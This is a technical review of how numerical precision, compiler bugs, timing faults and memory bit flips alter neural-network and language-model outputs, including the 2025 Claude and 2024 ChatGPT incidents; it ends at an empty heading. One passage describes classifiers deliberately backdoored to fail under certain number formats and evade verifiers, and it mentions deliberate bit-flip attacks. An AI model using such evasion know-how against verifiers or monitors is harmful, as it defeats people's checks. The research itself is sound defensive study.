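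Reasoning models are especially sensitive to rounding differences because they write long texts and the most likely next words often have nearly equal probabilities. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, making "have" the more likely word.

Float32 needs roughly twice the memory and time of bfloat16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 but converts them to float32 just before each multiplication. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of examples diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full float32.

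More precision doesn't always bring two computations closer. Du and colleagues tried to make TinyLlama produce the same text in bfloat16 and float16 by recomputing the last multiplication in float32. When they did this only at steps with margins below 0.001, the share of identical texts rose from 41% to 63%. Recomputing at every step gave 60%, and extending the recomputation to earlier layers gave only 44%. The extra recomputation disturbed steps that already agreed, and some of those changes led to new differences later. The selective method also stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more.

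### Training a model to have larger margins

Another way to reduce changes is to train the model to be more decisive. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\text{penalty} = \max(0,\; m - \text{logit margin})$$

The penalty is zero if the margin is at least $m$ and grows as the margin shrinks below $m$. The threshold $m$ is twice the 99.9th percentile of the changes that batching caused, so nearly all of those changes would be too small to reverse the order of two tokens with a margin of $m$.

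The researchers tested the method on a model with half a billion weights and compared it with ordinary training on the same maths problems. The number of changed tokens fell from 197 to 128, and the share of answers whose text depended on the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The training discourages near-ties but can't rule them out, and it doesn't reduce the rounding differences. Where tokens still changed, the median margin was the same as before. When the researchers tested the model on programming tasks, the benefit disappeared.

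### What can still be predicted

Average accuracy on a large test is usually predictable, but which questions a model gets right may not be. Du and colleagues gave a 3-billion-weight Qwen model 100 maths problems and found 27% accuracy in one 16-bit format and 28% in the other. Nineteen answers changed between right and wrong, but the changes in each direction almost cancelled out. A Llama model that solved 66% of the problems changed only 2% of its answers. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on a server altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems, or 2.5%.

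A text's function is often more stable than its wording. On a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that only 26.2% of the programs were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% gave the same test result.

Rounding has only a small effect on probabilities. If two tokens each have a 50% chance, a typical shift of 0.037 in the gap between their logits changes the split to about 51–49. Someone predicting how often a model gives an answer, rather than which answer it gives on one occasion, can usually ignore this. Averaging over many random samples also helps. Yuan and colleagues found that with 16 samples per AIME problem in bfloat16, the DeepSeek model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across six hardware settings. With 64 samples, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points.

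Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that stable probabilities and stable meaning are better goals than bit-identical outputs, because a single fixed answer hides the range of answers a model might give. This is a good reason to test a model with many random samples. It is a weaker argument against batch-invariant kernels, which only prevent other users' requests from affecting the result, so software can use them and still sample at random.

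Small differences can also matter more when they recur throughout training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from texts it has generated, and the training software recomputes the probability of each token in them. Xin and colleagues found that with standard kernels, only 1.0% to 47.7% of these probabilities exactly matched those computed during generation. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when the software didn't correct for the mismatch. It stayed stable when the software applied a standard statistical correction or when the two calculations matched exactly.

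### Competition for experts

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. A near-tie between experts works like a near-tie between tokens, but occurs inside the network. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) explains that a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert, which then applies different weights. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports outputs from such models that changed with the batch. The test didn't record which experts the routers chose, so routing is a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

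Other users' requests can also affect the output for reasons unrelated to rounding. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert can process at once. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) defines the limit as a chosen factor times the average number of tokens per expert. For example, if 64 tokens each go to one of eight experts, the average is eight, and a factor of 1.5 gives a limit of 12. If 15 tokens are assigned to the same expert, the layer leaves out that expert's contribution for three of them. Depending on the rule, these may be the last to arrive, the lowest-scoring, or a random selection.

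So a user's token may reach an expert when the server is processing one set of requests and miss it when the server is processing another. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) write in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that a model that mixes different users' tokens like this is deterministic only for the whole batch. More precise arithmetic wouldn't help, because the limit makes each output depend on everyone's input even when the arithmetic is exact. Batch-invariant kernels wouldn't help either. Xin and colleagues explicitly assume that each output depends mathematically only on its own request, which isn't true here. Removing the limit would solve the problem.

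### A linear network that isn't linear

Rounding can also be part of how a network works. A linear network computes only weighted sums, with no nonlinear steps between layers. In exact arithmetic, any number of these layers is equivalent to a single layer, so adding layers doesn't let the network compute anything new.

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network that gets around this limit. The smallest positive normal float32 number, $m$, is about $10^{-38}$, and the software replaced anything closer to zero with zero. Multiplying $3m$ by 0.5 gives $1.5m$, but multiplying $1.5m$ by 0.5 gives 0 instead of $0.75m$. Halving the input from $3m$ to $1.5m$ doesn't halve the output, so the multiplication isn't linear.

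Jakob Foerster scaled the network's activations down to this range. Ordinary training can't detect the effect because it calculates gradients as if the arithmetic were exact, so he used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and measure which ones help. The network classified 96.7% of unseen handwritten digits correctly, compared with 92% for the same linear network with ordinary training. Someone who analysed the weights in exact arithmetic would miss the nonlinear steps that made this possible. The effect also depends on a software setting, because some systems keep numbers smaller than $m$ instead of replacing them with zero.

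### Robustness proofs that fail in use

A robustness verifier tries to prove that no small change to an input, such as slightly altered pixels in an image, can change a network's classification. Most verifiers prove this for the function computed in exact arithmetic, without rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding could make two verifiers' conclusions wrong.

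Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this gap deliberately. One of their detectors is an artificial neuron that computes

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

from left to right. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They connected this neuron to a hidden mechanism that makes a digit classifier give wrong answers. The classifier was right 98.11% of the time in one format and 0.11% in the other.

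A second detector responds to the order of addition. On one GPU setup, that classifier scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. None of the eight verifiers in the study reliably detected the format-dependent mechanism or the hardest order-dependent one. However, that order-dependent mechanism never activated in the eight environments the researchers tried.

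These failures require someone to tamper with the weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also tested three normally trained image classifiers with a verifier proved correct for exact arithmetic. Murray found false guarantees only for input changes between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter in practice, and none at the standard sizes of 0.141 to 0.3.

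He then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to each value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the combined effect afterwards. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, but in float32 the large intermediate numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier still guaranteed 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those guarantees were false. The same alteration to a classifier of small colour photographs produced 370 false guarantees, or 7.9% of the total.

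The original verifier measures the gap between the top two scores and checks that no allowed change to the input could close it. If $L$ is the most the gap can change per unit of change in the input, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed change, the condition is that the gap must exceed $L\varepsilon$. Murray adds a term $D$ for the most that rounding could contribute:

$$\text{gap} > L\varepsilon + D$$

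The new verifier rejects every guarantee he had shown to be false, and it still guarantees nearly as many correct answers as before, except on the colour photographs. The bound assumes that the machine rounds each operation to the nearest representable number, so it doesn't cover errors from a compiler that produces the wrong instructions or a chip that returns the wrong product.

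## Software bugs and timing-dependent errors

Compilers sometimes produce the wrong instructions, and circuits sometimes produce their results too late. Both problems can change a trained network's output far more than rounding does, even though its weights stay the same.

### How Claude lost its most likely token

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained about poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three overlapping software bugs. One sent some short requests to servers configured for very long texts. The other two affected how Claude chose tokens on Google's TPUs. The one that was harder to diagnose involved XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into TPU instructions.

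To choose each token Claude writes, the software first excludes very unlikely tokens. It ranks the tokens and keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. It then draws one of the remaining tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. The models are too large for one chip, so they run on several, which have to exchange data to produce the ranking.

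In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. This happened because operations that should have agreed on the most probable token were comparing slightly different numbers. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but part of the TPU works natively in float32, and XLA's default settings let it convert some operations to float32 for speed.

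For example, suppose "Paris" has the highest probability, 0.4008. One operation finds this maximum in float32, and the next keeps only tokens whose probability is at least as high. If the second operation reads the probabilities in bfloat16, it gets 0.4004 for "Paris", the closest number in that format. Because 0.4004 is less than 0.4008, the software discards "Paris".

The engineers added a workaround, then in late August 2025 rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. This bug was in the approximate top-k operation, which the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. Its designers accepted that it might make mistakes among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. On TPUs, however, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and left out the most probable token, although the same code worked correctly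 on ordinary processors (CPUs).

If this bug makes the top-k operation leave out "Paris", the software prints "located" or a less likely token, even if "Paris" had a large logit margin.

The bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Batch sizes change with server load, which may be why the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also depended on which operations ran before or after the top-k step, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Compilers often optimise neighbouring operations together, so a change elsewhere in the program can change the instructions for the same step.

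Anthropic's routine tests did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single wrong token. Engineers first observed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. They reversed it for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar symptoms. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation and moved some other operations to float32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

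InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an outside engineer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. Such a test might have caught the bug, since Anthropic eventually reproduced it with a short program, but the test would have had to use one of the affected batch sizes and configurations.

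The two faults departed from the exact function in different ways. The conversion to float32 was permitted, so the engineers' code had left the number format partly open. In the top-k bug, the compiled instructions didn't do what the source code described. In principle, someone with the compiled instructions and the full batch could have predicted both failures without knowing the condition of a particular chip, but engineers found them by running the code and comparing results.

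### Wrong languages and nonsense words

On 25 August, Anthropic also deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some of Claude's code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

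ChatGPT had a more dramatic failure on 20 February 2024, producing nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that kernels gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations after the company introduced an optimisation. The software represents each token by a number, and it was choosing slightly wrong numbers. These numbers are only labels, so nearby numbers can stand for unrelated text, and a small error can turn a sentence into nonsense.

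Seven minutes after its first public notice, OpenAI announced that it had identified the problem. It reported normal operation about seven and a half hours after that first notice. Anthropic's bugs took weeks to find because most answers still looked reasonable.

The weights were unchanged in all these incidents, so even a perfect account of what the models had learned would not have been enough to predict the failures. A researcher who blamed the weights could have spent weeks looking for features that confuse English with Thai and found nothing relevant. Comparing servers would have been quicker, because the Thai and Chinese characters did not appear when Claude ran on other companies' cloud platforms.

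An account of the learned algorithm still helps predict what happens after the bug inserts a wrong token. The model continues from the altered text, and whether it corrects the mistake or builds on it depends on its weights.

### Race conditions and unordered additions

A faulty kernel can give the same wrong result every time it processes the same batch. Other errors depend on exactly when events happen on the chip. In a race condition, for example, the result depends on which of several simultaneous processes acts first.

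Suppose two threads, which are streams of instructions that a GPU runs in parallel, update a running total of 10. The first has to add 3 and the second has to add 4. Both read the total before either has changed it, so the first writes 13 and the second writes 14. The stored result is 13 or 14, depending on which thread writes last, instead of the correct total of 17.

Programmers can prevent this with an atomic addition, in which the hardware reads, adds and writes in one indivisible step. The total is then 17 whichever thread goes first. But atomic additions don't determine the order in which threads add their numbers, so rounding can still differ. Any of the resulting totals is correct under the program's specification, which allows any order, whereas the lost update in the first example is a bug.

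*Mojo* (2026) describes a related problem between kernels. A GPU can run two kernels at once, and if both write to the same place in memory, the order of the writes is undefined. The final value might then differ by much more than a rounding error.

*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) reports that modern language models rarely use unordered atomic additions when generating text. These additions matter more in graph neural networks, which process items joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. For each item, the network adds up information from its neighbours, and standard software often does this with atomic additions.

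Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility*, trained a small graph network 1,000 times to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven classes. The inputs were identical, and the only source of variation was one operation that added numbers in no fixed order. After ten passes through the data, all 1,000 networks had different weights but a similar loss. Thread timing therefore affected the exact function that training produced, but had no noticeable effect on how well it fitted the data.

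This variation doesn't always behave like random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Shanmugavelu and colleagues repeatedly added up a million numbers and found that the variation was bell-shaped when groups of threads first combined their numbers in a fixed order and used atomic additions only for the partial sums, but not when every thread added its number directly to the total. They couldn't explain the second distribution because NVIDIA doesn't publish the details of how its GPUs schedule threads.

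A kernel can avoid the variation by adding the partial sums in a fixed order too. It must ensure that every group has written its partial sum before the final addition starts. This made the sum less than 0.2% slower on an older NVIDIA GPU and up to 7.8% slower on a newer one. On an AMD GPU, a fixed-order method was the fastest tested. The slowdown was much larger for the whole graph network, where training took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18.

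Hardware can also remove the variation. Groq's chips run every operation on a schedule fixed in advance to the clock cycle. The graph network made predictions about 30 times faster on a Groq chip than on the GPU, though some of the researchers who reported this worked for a Groq company.

### Signals that miss the clock edge

Even with a fixed order of operations, each circuit has to finish in time. A digital chip stores its intermediate results at regular clock ticks, called clock edges. If a signal hasn't settled by the next edge, which engineers call a timing violation, the chip stores whatever the wire carries at that moment.

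Voltage strongly affects how long a signal takes. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the standard approximation

$$t \propto \frac{V}{(V - V_{th})^{\alpha}}$$

Here $t$ is the delay of one gate, $V$ is the supply voltage, $V_{th}$ is the threshold voltage at which a transistor switches on, and $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2. If $V_{th}$ is 0.3 volts and $\alpha$ is 1.5, lowering the supply from 0.9 to 0.6 volts makes each gate 1.9 times slower. A chain of gates that took 0.4 nanoseconds now takes 0.75, which is too slow for a clock that ticks every 0.5 nanoseconds.

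Ageing also slows transistors, because years of electrical stress create defects that raise the threshold voltage. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, put the rise at about 0.05 volts after ten years. In the example above, that would slow the gates by 14% at 0.9 volts, and the signal would still arrive in time, but at 0.6 volts it would slow them by 31%. An aged chip can therefore work normally until its power management lowers the voltage and it starts making errors. In Sarmadi and colleagues' simulation of an image classifier built entirely in hardware, the wear expected in transistors under stress 20% of the time caused a 50% drop in accuracy at 0.6 volts.

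Timing violations tend to affect the most significant bits of a sum, because carries have to travel up to them. Adding 1 to 127 changes the binary number 01111111 to 10000000. If the lower bits have changed but the carry hasn't yet reached the top bit, the chip stores 0 instead of 128.

Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, simulated an accelerator with 1,024 multiply-and-add units at 0.5 volts. Each unit kept a 24-bit running total, and the errors fell almost entirely in the top seven bits. When the simulation included realistic manufacturing differences between transistors, errors reached down to the twelfth bit. Timing errors in a single unit reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to 0%.

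They ignored the unreliable top bits and trained networks whose sums were small enough not to need them. Together with slower clocks for some layers, this reduced energy use by an average of 39% with little loss of accuracy. A full explanation of why these networks have their particular weights would have to include how quickly signals travel through the chip.

Large accelerators also have many places where an error can occur. *ThUnderVolt* (2018) gives the example of a chip with about 65,000 multiply-and-add units. If each unit makes a timing error only once in 100,000 clock cycles, there is about a 50% chance of an error somewhere on the chip in any given cycle.

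### Timing errors on real chips

Most of these figures come from simulations, but researchers have also run real hardware at voltages too low for it to work reliably. In *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020) ran five image classifiers on three boards of the same model. The boards used FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The normal supply was 0.85 volts. On average, accuracy stayed the same down to 0.57 volts, fell rapidly below that, and was no better than guessing at 0.54 volts, where the boards began to crash. The lowest safe voltage varied by 0.031 volts between boards, about the same as the gap between the first loss of accuracy and the crash. Predicting errors in that range would therefore require measurements of the particular board.

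They would also need its temperature. Heat accelerates ageing, but at low voltage the boards in this experiment made fewer errors at 52°C than at 34°C. In modern chips at low voltage, transistors switch faster when they are warm.

In *Understanding Timing Error Characteristics from Overclocked Systolic Multiply–Accumulate Arrays in FPGAs*, Chamberlin, Gerber and colleagues (2024) kept the voltage normal and raised the clock speed instead. Their circuit, which multiplied two small matrices, was designed for 125 megahertz but made no errors up to 310 megahertz. One bit of the output was wrong at 315 megahertz, and 12 to 14 bits were wrong at 420.

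The errors were repetitive. When the researchers ran the same multiplication 4,000 times at each speed, each number in the output usually took only one or two wrong values at a given speed, and never more than seven, out of 131,071 possible. Random bit flips are therefore a poor description of timing errors. For a fixed input, chip and clock speed, an engineer could list the likely wrong answers after some measurements.

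Design software can sometimes predict where the errors will start. The chip in *VeSGA* (2026) runs a classifier simpler than a neural network. When the researchers lowered its voltage and then sped up the clock, the first errors appeared in the block the software had listed as having the least time to spare.

GPUs have shown milder effects. Omidi and colleagues lowered the voltage of an NVIDIA RTX 3090 from 1.031 to 0.806 volts and repeated a multiplication a billion times. Nearly all the wrong bits were in the fraction part of the floating-point numbers, where they change a value only slightly, and a trained network's accuracy hardly changed. This is compatible with the simulations by Maras and colleagues, which used whole-number arithmetic and a chip running too fast for its voltage, whereas the GPU was at the lowest voltage at which it remained stable.

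The effect of a timing error also depends on what the network does. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, flipped random bits in the calculations of an AI agent that plays Minecraft. In this agent, a language model plans the steps of a task, and a smaller network controls each movement. The agent's success rate collapsed when about 2 in 100 million bits were wrong in the planner, but the controller could tolerate about 1 in 10,000. One bad plan can misdirect hundreds of movements, whereas the controller can correct a bad movement at the next step. The planner also has a few unusually large activations, which make the rescaling steps between its layers more sensitive to errors.

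### Correct answers that arrive too late

Slowing the clock gives signals more time to settle, but the computation takes longer. Salami and colleagues could run their boards at 0.54 volts without losing accuracy by lowering the clock from 333 to 200 megahertz, which cut throughput to 70% of normal. At that rate, a network that normally takes 30 milliseconds to process a camera image would take 43. If the camera delivers 30 images a second, the network has only 33 milliseconds for each. It would still give the right answer for every image it finished, but it would fall further behind with each one.

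Real-time systems, such as the controls of a car or robot, have to deliver each result before a deadline. Avižienis and colleagues count a late result as a failure even if its content is correct. To predict whether a result will be late, an engineer needs to know the clock speed, how long data takes to arrive from memory, and what else the chip is doing, as well as the specified program.

Average speed isn't enough either. A network might take 20 milliseconds on average but 50 milliseconds for one image in a thousand, perhaps because another program is using the memory. If it had to process 30 images a second, it would miss a deadline about every 33 seconds. A chatbot's user would hardly notice the extra 30 milliseconds, but a robot may need the result on time to keep its balance.

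Correcting an arithmetic error can cause a missed deadline. Xie and colleagues point out that many methods recompute a result when they detect an error, and a real-time system may not have time for this. Their simulated controller takes 0.94 milliseconds per decision. If it had to decide every 1.5 milliseconds, it would have time to compute each decision once but not twice. Their method instead replaces impossibly large values with zero, which gives a slightly wrong result on time.

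### When measuring changes the result

Monitoring a system takes time and changes what the chip does, so it can change errors that depend on timing. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, heavily monitored defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters, and the error rate fell on two of them. The monitored runs also produced anomalies that had not appeared without monitoring, including invalid values called NaNs ("not a number"). Zheng and colleagues suggest that the monitoring altered instruction timing and thread scheduling. Programmers call a bug that changes or disappears under observation a Heisenbug. Anthropic's compiler bug was also a Heisenbug, because it depended on whether debugging tools were on.

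The same problem can affect researchers who study a network by recording its activations. To record an activation, the software has to save a value that it might otherwise have used immediately and discarded. The compiler may then be unable to combine two operations, or may round to bfloat16 a number that it would otherwise have kept in float32. The specified program the researcher studies then differs slightly from the one users run.

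The changes that monitoring makes to a run rarely matter for finding out what a network has learned, because the weights are the same and most logit margins are much larger than the rounding differences. They matter a great deal for explaining a rare failure. If the failure disappears when monitoring is on, the recorded activations come from a run without the failure, so they are not evidence that the unmonitored system was working correctly, let alone that the weights caused the original failure.

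A simple check is to compare the final outputs with and without monitoring. If they match bit for bit on the same inputs, the monitoring probably didn't disturb the computation. For intermittent errors, the check needs many runs. If a chip makes an error in one run out of 1,000, 100 monitored runs have a 90% chance of all being correct even if monitoring has no effect on the error.

Another option is to leave monitoring on permanently, so that the system being studied is the same as the one in use. Detailed monitoring is usually too slow for this. Zheng and colleagues found that checking the output of every kernel added 683.9% to the running time. Checking only when GPUs exchanged data added 4.3%, but could not identify which kernel had gone wrong.

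## Bit flips in stored numbers

A timing error corrupts a number while the chip is computing it, but a correctly computed number can also change later in memory. If that number is one of the model's weights, the chip runs the right program on a slightly different network until someone reloads the weights.

### How a stored bit changes

A GPU holds a model's weights mainly in DRAM, memory that stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory must rewrite every cell many times a second. Caches on the processor use SRAM, which stores each bit in a few transistors that hold each other in one of two states.

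Particle strikes can flip stored bits. Cosmic rays create neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits an atom in a chip can release charged fragments. If enough of that charge reaches a memory cell, a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. The cell is unharmed and works normally once the system writes a new value, so engineers call this a soft error.

A weak DRAM cell leaks unusually fast and can lose its bit before the next rewrite, perhaps only when the chip is warm. In *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues (2021) aimed a neutron beam at a GPU's memory to produce many strikes quickly. The beam damaged some cells, causing intermittent errors that the researchers had to separate from the soft errors they wanted to count.

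Memory cells also sit so close together that activity in one row can flip bits in neighbouring rows, as *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) explains. An attacker can cause these flips deliberately and may need very few to do serious damage.

### What error-correcting memory repairs and what it misses

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data. Suppose it protects four data bits, a, b, c and d, with three check bits. The first records whether a, b and d contain an odd number of 1s, the second does the same for a, c and d, and the third for b, c and d. If a flips, the first two checks fail and the third passes. No other single flip produces that pattern, so the memory controller can flip a back.

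If a and b both flip, the second and third checks fail, just as they would if only c had flipped. To prevent a wrong repair, designers add a further check bit that covers all the others. Its check fails after one flip but passes after two, so the controller can report a double flip as an error it cannot fix. This scheme is called SECDED, short for single error correction, double error detection. Three flips can still look like one, and the controller then changes the wrong bit and raises no alarm.

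Separate strikes rarely hit the same small group of bits, but a single strike can flip several bits. Sullivan and colleagues found that these multi-bit errors cluster in patterns that reflect the memory's structure. They estimated that codes designed around those patterns could reduce the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED, with no extra check bits.

NVIDIA's recent Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs correct single-bit errors in their main memory. When the hardware detects an error it can't correct, it stops using that part of the memory and can substitute a spare row. On the A100 and H100, it also terminates any program that was using the bad address, according to *Story of Two GPUs* (2025). If these measures work, an uncorrectable error causes a crash or a delay instead of a wrong answer.

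Protection on the processor is less uniform. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which sets out when customers can return a faulty GPU, distinguishes SRAM with SECDED from SRAM with only parity, a single check bit that can detect one flip but can't locate it. Huang, Di and Li (2026) point out in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that some GPUs and on-chip components lack full error correction. Memory codes also don't check arithmetic. If a circuit multiplies incorrectly, the memory computes check bits for the wrong product, so the codes don't detect the error.

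*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical share of wrong bits at $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-11}$ in error-corrected DRAM and $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-8}$ in on-chip SRAM. A model with 8 billion bfloat16 weights occupies 128 billion bits, so at the DRAM rates it would contain about 0.1 to 1.3 wrong bits. The paper gives no time period for these figures, so they are more useful for choosing test conditions than for predicting how often bits will flip in a data centre.

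### One weight and four possible flips

In bfloat16, the weight 0.5 is stored as 0 01111110 0000000, with a sign bit of 0, an exponent of 126 and a fraction of 0. Suppose this weight belongs to one neuron in a layer of four. The neuron multiplies the weight by an input of 1 and adds 1.5 from its other inputs, which gives 2. The other three neurons output 4, −4 and 8.

Language models regularly rescale such values with a normalisation layer. A common type divides each value by the root mean square of them all:

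$$\hat{h}_i = \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\left(h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2 + h_4^2\right)}}$$

Here the root mean square is 5, so the four values become 0.4, 0.8, −0.8 and 1.6. Suppose that the logit for "Paris" exceeds the logit for "Lyon" by $2\hat{h}_4 - \hat{h}_1$, which is 2.8. The table shows what happens if one bit of the weight flips, assuming the arithmetic after the neuron is exact.

| Flipped bit | New weight | Neuron's output | "Paris" logit minus "Lyon" logit |
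|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Sign | −0.5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | −2.0 |

Rounding removes the effect of the first flip. The neuron's output should now be 2.004, but bfloat16 numbers just above 2 are 0.016 apart, so the chip stores 2. The sign flip does change the output, but "Paris" still scores highest, in this case by a slightly larger margin than before. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit reduces the weight to almost zero, but the model still works because the other inputs supply most of the neuron's output.

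Flipping the highest exponent bit, by contrast, makes the neuron's output far larger than the other three, so normalisation turns the four values into 2 and three numbers indistinguishable from 0. In a layer of $n$ neurons, no normalised value can exceed $\sqrt{n}$, so normalisation limits the size of the error. But it also erases the information in every other neuron, including the one that favoured "Paris", and the model answers "Lyon".

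Real software may fail differently. If it squares the values in float32, the square of $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ overflows to infinity. Dividing by infinity turns all four values into 0, and the two logits tie. With an input of 4 instead of 1, the neuron's output would itself become infinite, and normalisation would produce a NaN. With an input of 0, the damaged weight would have no effect. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the input, the number format and the code as well as the weights.

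Flipping the weight's highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes the weight enormous, and flipping any one of the other fifteen bits does not. Six of the exponent bits are 1s, and flipping any of them makes the weight smaller. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles the weight to 1. The highest exponent bit is also 0 in any weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all the weights in a language model.

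### Fault injection into language models

The belief that neural networks tolerate random bit flips comes mainly from work on classifiers, such as those that label images, according to *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025). A classifier makes one decision per input, but an early error in a language model's answer can affect everything after it.

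Sun and colleagues tested language models with more than 13 million fault injections, using software to flip bits at random positions and comparing the results with normal runs. They flipped two bits in each damaged weight because they assumed that error-correcting memory would repair single flips. They flipped one or two bits of an activation to imitate errors in calculation. Performance fell by 2.28% on average relative to the undamaged models. The largest drop was 13.09%, for a Qwen model with damaged weights on school maths problems.

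Corrupted weights did more harm than corrupted activations. A model uses each weight for every token. In one run that Sun and colleagues traced, a corrupted weight therefore changed the same neuron's output at every position in the text, and the next layer spread the error to all its neurons. A corrupted activation initially affected only one token, and a normalisation layer then masked the error.

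Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per trial in three models and tested them on 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by no more than about 5 percentage points on any task.

Such averages can hide rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with its weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers. Each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits, or about 3 in every 10,000. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 made it collapse. The researchers replayed individual flips from some of those 26 trials and found single bits that could cause the collapse alone.

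Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers of an A100 GPU while it ran six small language models. With one flip, an average of 78.3% of runs still produced the correct output, and most of the others crashed. With eight flips, only 14.4% were unaffected.

Most of the crashes came from corrupted memory addresses. Corrupted addresses also caused 11% of the silent errors, for example when a kernel wrote a correct result to the wrong place. The other 89% came from wrong numerical values. Researchers who edit only weights and activations miss the address errors, because addresses are part of the specified program and have no counterpart in the exact function.

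### Bit position and number format

All three research groups found that the highest exponent bit matters most. Chai and colleagues injected 500 bit flips at each of ten positions in 32-bit registers. Flips in the lower bits caused silent errors in less than 1% of runs, but flips in the highest exponent bit caused them in 23.4% of runs on GPT-2 and 24.2% on Llama 3.2. In one case, a value of about 0.2 became $6.8 \times 10^{37}$ and spread through the later calculations. Flips in the adjacent sign bit did far less damage.

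Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with activations in float16. A Phi model normally answered 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Flips in the highest exponent bit reduced this to 62.79%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, reduced the damage to the older models BERT and GPT-2 by combining protection of the exponent bits with extra training.

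The number format determines how much a bit flip can change a value. In float16, which has only five exponent bits, flipping the highest one turns 0.5 into 32,768, a large error but far smaller than the one in bfloat16. Weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers have no exponent of their own. If one step represents 0.01, the software stores 0.5 as 50, and flipping the top bit gives −78, which represents −0.78.

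Sun et al. and Huang et al. both rank whole-number formats as the most resilient, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float32 covers about the same range as bfloat16, but a random flip is half as likely to hit its highest exponent bit, because each number has twice as many bits. Sun et al. found that a Qwen model in 4-bit or 8-bit format kept nearly 100% of its performance. However, OPT-125M collapsed in rare cases even in an 8-bit format.

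### Tasks, layers and experts

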